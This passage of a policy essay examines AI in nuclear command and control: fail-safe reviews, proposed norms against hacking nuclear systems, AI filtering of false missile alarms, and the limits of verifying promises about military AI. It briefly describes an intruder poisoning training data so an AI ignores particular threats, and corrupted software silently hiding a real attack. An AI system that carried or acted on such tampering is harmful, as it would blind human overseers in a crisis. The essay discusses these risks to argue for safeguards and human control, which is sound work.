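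A review limited to NC3 could miss that influence. The false report about a Chinese ship shows why a review should trace important information back to its source, even if someone appears to have checked it already. The review team would also need an unusual mix of AI and nuclear expertise. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI.

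Reviews help only if governments act on them. After the Minuteman outages of 1998, the Air Force never made some of the changes investigators recommended. An updated AI model may also behave differently from the one reviewers tested, so a major update should trigger at least a partial review before the next scheduled one.

### Putting nuclear command off limits to hackers

States could also promise not to hack each other's NC3. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommended an international norm against such hacking, starting with talks between the United States and Russia. They worried mainly that a state that found an intruder in its nuclear systems might take the intrusion for the start of an attack, even if the intruder had got there by accident.

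They acknowledged two serious obstacles. Many command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and armed forces have traditionally attacked an enemy's communications early in a conventional war, so a state might refuse to put such a useful target off limits. Any agreement would also be "essentially impossible to verify".

Secrecy is part of the reason. A state cannot prove that it has no hidden access to a rival's network, and the rival may not want to reveal how it detects intruders. Spying and preparing an attack also begin the same way, so malware that only copies data might later deliver something destructive. A ban on sabotage alone would leave the victim guessing about the purpose of an intrusion. A ban on all access would be clearer, but intelligence services would be reluctant to accept it.

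Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest that states could instead separate their nuclear systems from their conventional ones and warn others that any attack on the nuclear part would have serious consequences. An intruder would then find it harder to claim that the intrusion was a mistake. Separation would be expensive and would take continuing work to ensure that no forgotten connection remained. But unlike a promise about hacking, it would give the state some protection even if its rivals did not cooperate.

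A norm against attacking nuclear systems might also help after an attack. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that if states had agreed to one, a victim could more easily assume that a non-state group was responsible and avoid retaliating against another government. This would help if a third party were trying to start a war, but a government that secretly broke the agreement would benefit from the same assumption.

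Governments would have strong incentives to cheat on an agreement against cyber intrusions into nuclear systems. In the wargame on hacked nuclear forces, most teams that had a cyber weapon used it once the crisis became severe. An agreement may therefore do more to discourage careless intrusions in peacetime than to restrain a government that expects a nuclear attack.

### Uses of AI that may add safety

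Some analysts outside government also say AI could benefit NC3. Paul Scharre, who had earlier argued for keeping crews in nuclear bombers, wrote with Michael Depp in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought opportunities as well as risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they call China's statement with the United States a valuable first step. They find that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3.

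In March 2026, however, the head of Strategic Command described AI as "now integral" to the command's mission. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes this as evidence of a dangerous trend. The statement is compatible with Scharre and Depp's account, because the commander was talking about analysing large amounts of data, while they were comparing priorities across the whole department.

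Agahi describes several ways AI might prevent false alarms. Northrop Grumman has worked on software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect sensor readings that look faulty. Lin adds more routine uses, such as predicting which parts will soon fail, helping to vet staff who work with nuclear weapons, and recognising authorised people by how they walk.

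Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants much firmer limits. He argues that the speed AI makes possible could endanger human oversight of key decisions and the plans behind them. Participants at a forum before the December conference likewise heard that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis (Karim (2026), *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Mennesson and Harjani note that data for training and testing AI on nuclear operations is scarce. They also warn that an intruder could tamper with the training data to make a system ignore particular threats, and that nobody might notice until a crisis.

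Better filtering of false alarms would reduce distractions for operators, but they might trust the remaining alarms more because the software had approved them. Suppose sensors produce 1,000 false missile tracks in a year without any real attack. A filter that removes 99% of them leaves ten, all still false. In 1979, a training tape entered American warning computers, and somebody had to look outside the data to discover the mistake. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack.

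Lin therefore judges each use separately. He considers AI less risky if mistakes have minor consequences, the commercial world already does something similar, and people have time to review the output and can compare it with known facts. The risk is also lower if the rest of the system works without the AI and a separate safeguard limits the damage when the AI fails. Predicting when parts will wear out meets most of these conditions, while recommending a response to an apparent attack meets very few.

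Software that looks for faulty sensors gets a mixed result on the same tests. If it only flags a suspicious reading, operators can still see the original and compare it with other sensors, but if it silently removes the reading, an intruder who corrupted the software could hide a real attack, threatening the "always" half of the requirement. AI that watches for hackers should likewise not be able to disconnect a nuclear communications link by itself, because an intruder might deliberately trigger a disconnection.

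People disagree less about these cases than the public debate suggests. Few object to AI that predicts when a pump will fail, and Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a launch. The main dispute is about AI used for warning and advice, where it could expose a false alarm or make one more convincing. Before agencies connect a particular system to a leader's display, they should have to show that it exposes more false alarms than it makes more convincing, and that people can switch it off without losing the underlying data.

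### What a promise can do without verification

Limits on software are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines, but Lin points out that they cannot show what a computer is doing. Inspectors would have to see the code actually running on the computer, and a determined state could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that agreements to limit military AI are fundamentally unverifiable, and that states should not rely on them for protection against a first strike.

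A promise to keep people in charge of the launch decision is easier to keep than a limit on useful weapons. Most leaders want to keep that power anyway, and a state gains little by automating its own decision just because a rival has done so. A state would be more tempted to break restrictions on AI in warning systems, because it may believe that faster analysis would save its missiles. The narrow Biden–Xi statement is therefore more believable than a broad promise would be, but it protects against fewer risks.

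Even an unverified promise can affect the government that makes it, whether or not that government trusts other countries. Officials can turn the promise into design requirements, legislators can ask how a new system complies, and an engineer who objects to an automatic feature can cite it. These uses depend on clear wording, because a contractor can add an "approve" button to almost any system and claim that it is under human control.

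A promise to keep crews aboard nuclear bombers would be somewhat easier to verify, since an inspector can see a cockpit. But an aircraft built to fly with or without a crew would also pass that inspection. Inspectors would also need an agreement giving them access, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired earlier in 2026.

Governments could make their promises more credible, without revealing any weakness, by disclosing when a fail-safe review took place, whether the reviewers were independent, and how many recommendations the government had carried out. Rivals could not confirm the figures, but legislators with access to the classified version of the review could, and they could ask each year why the remaining recommendations were still outstanding.
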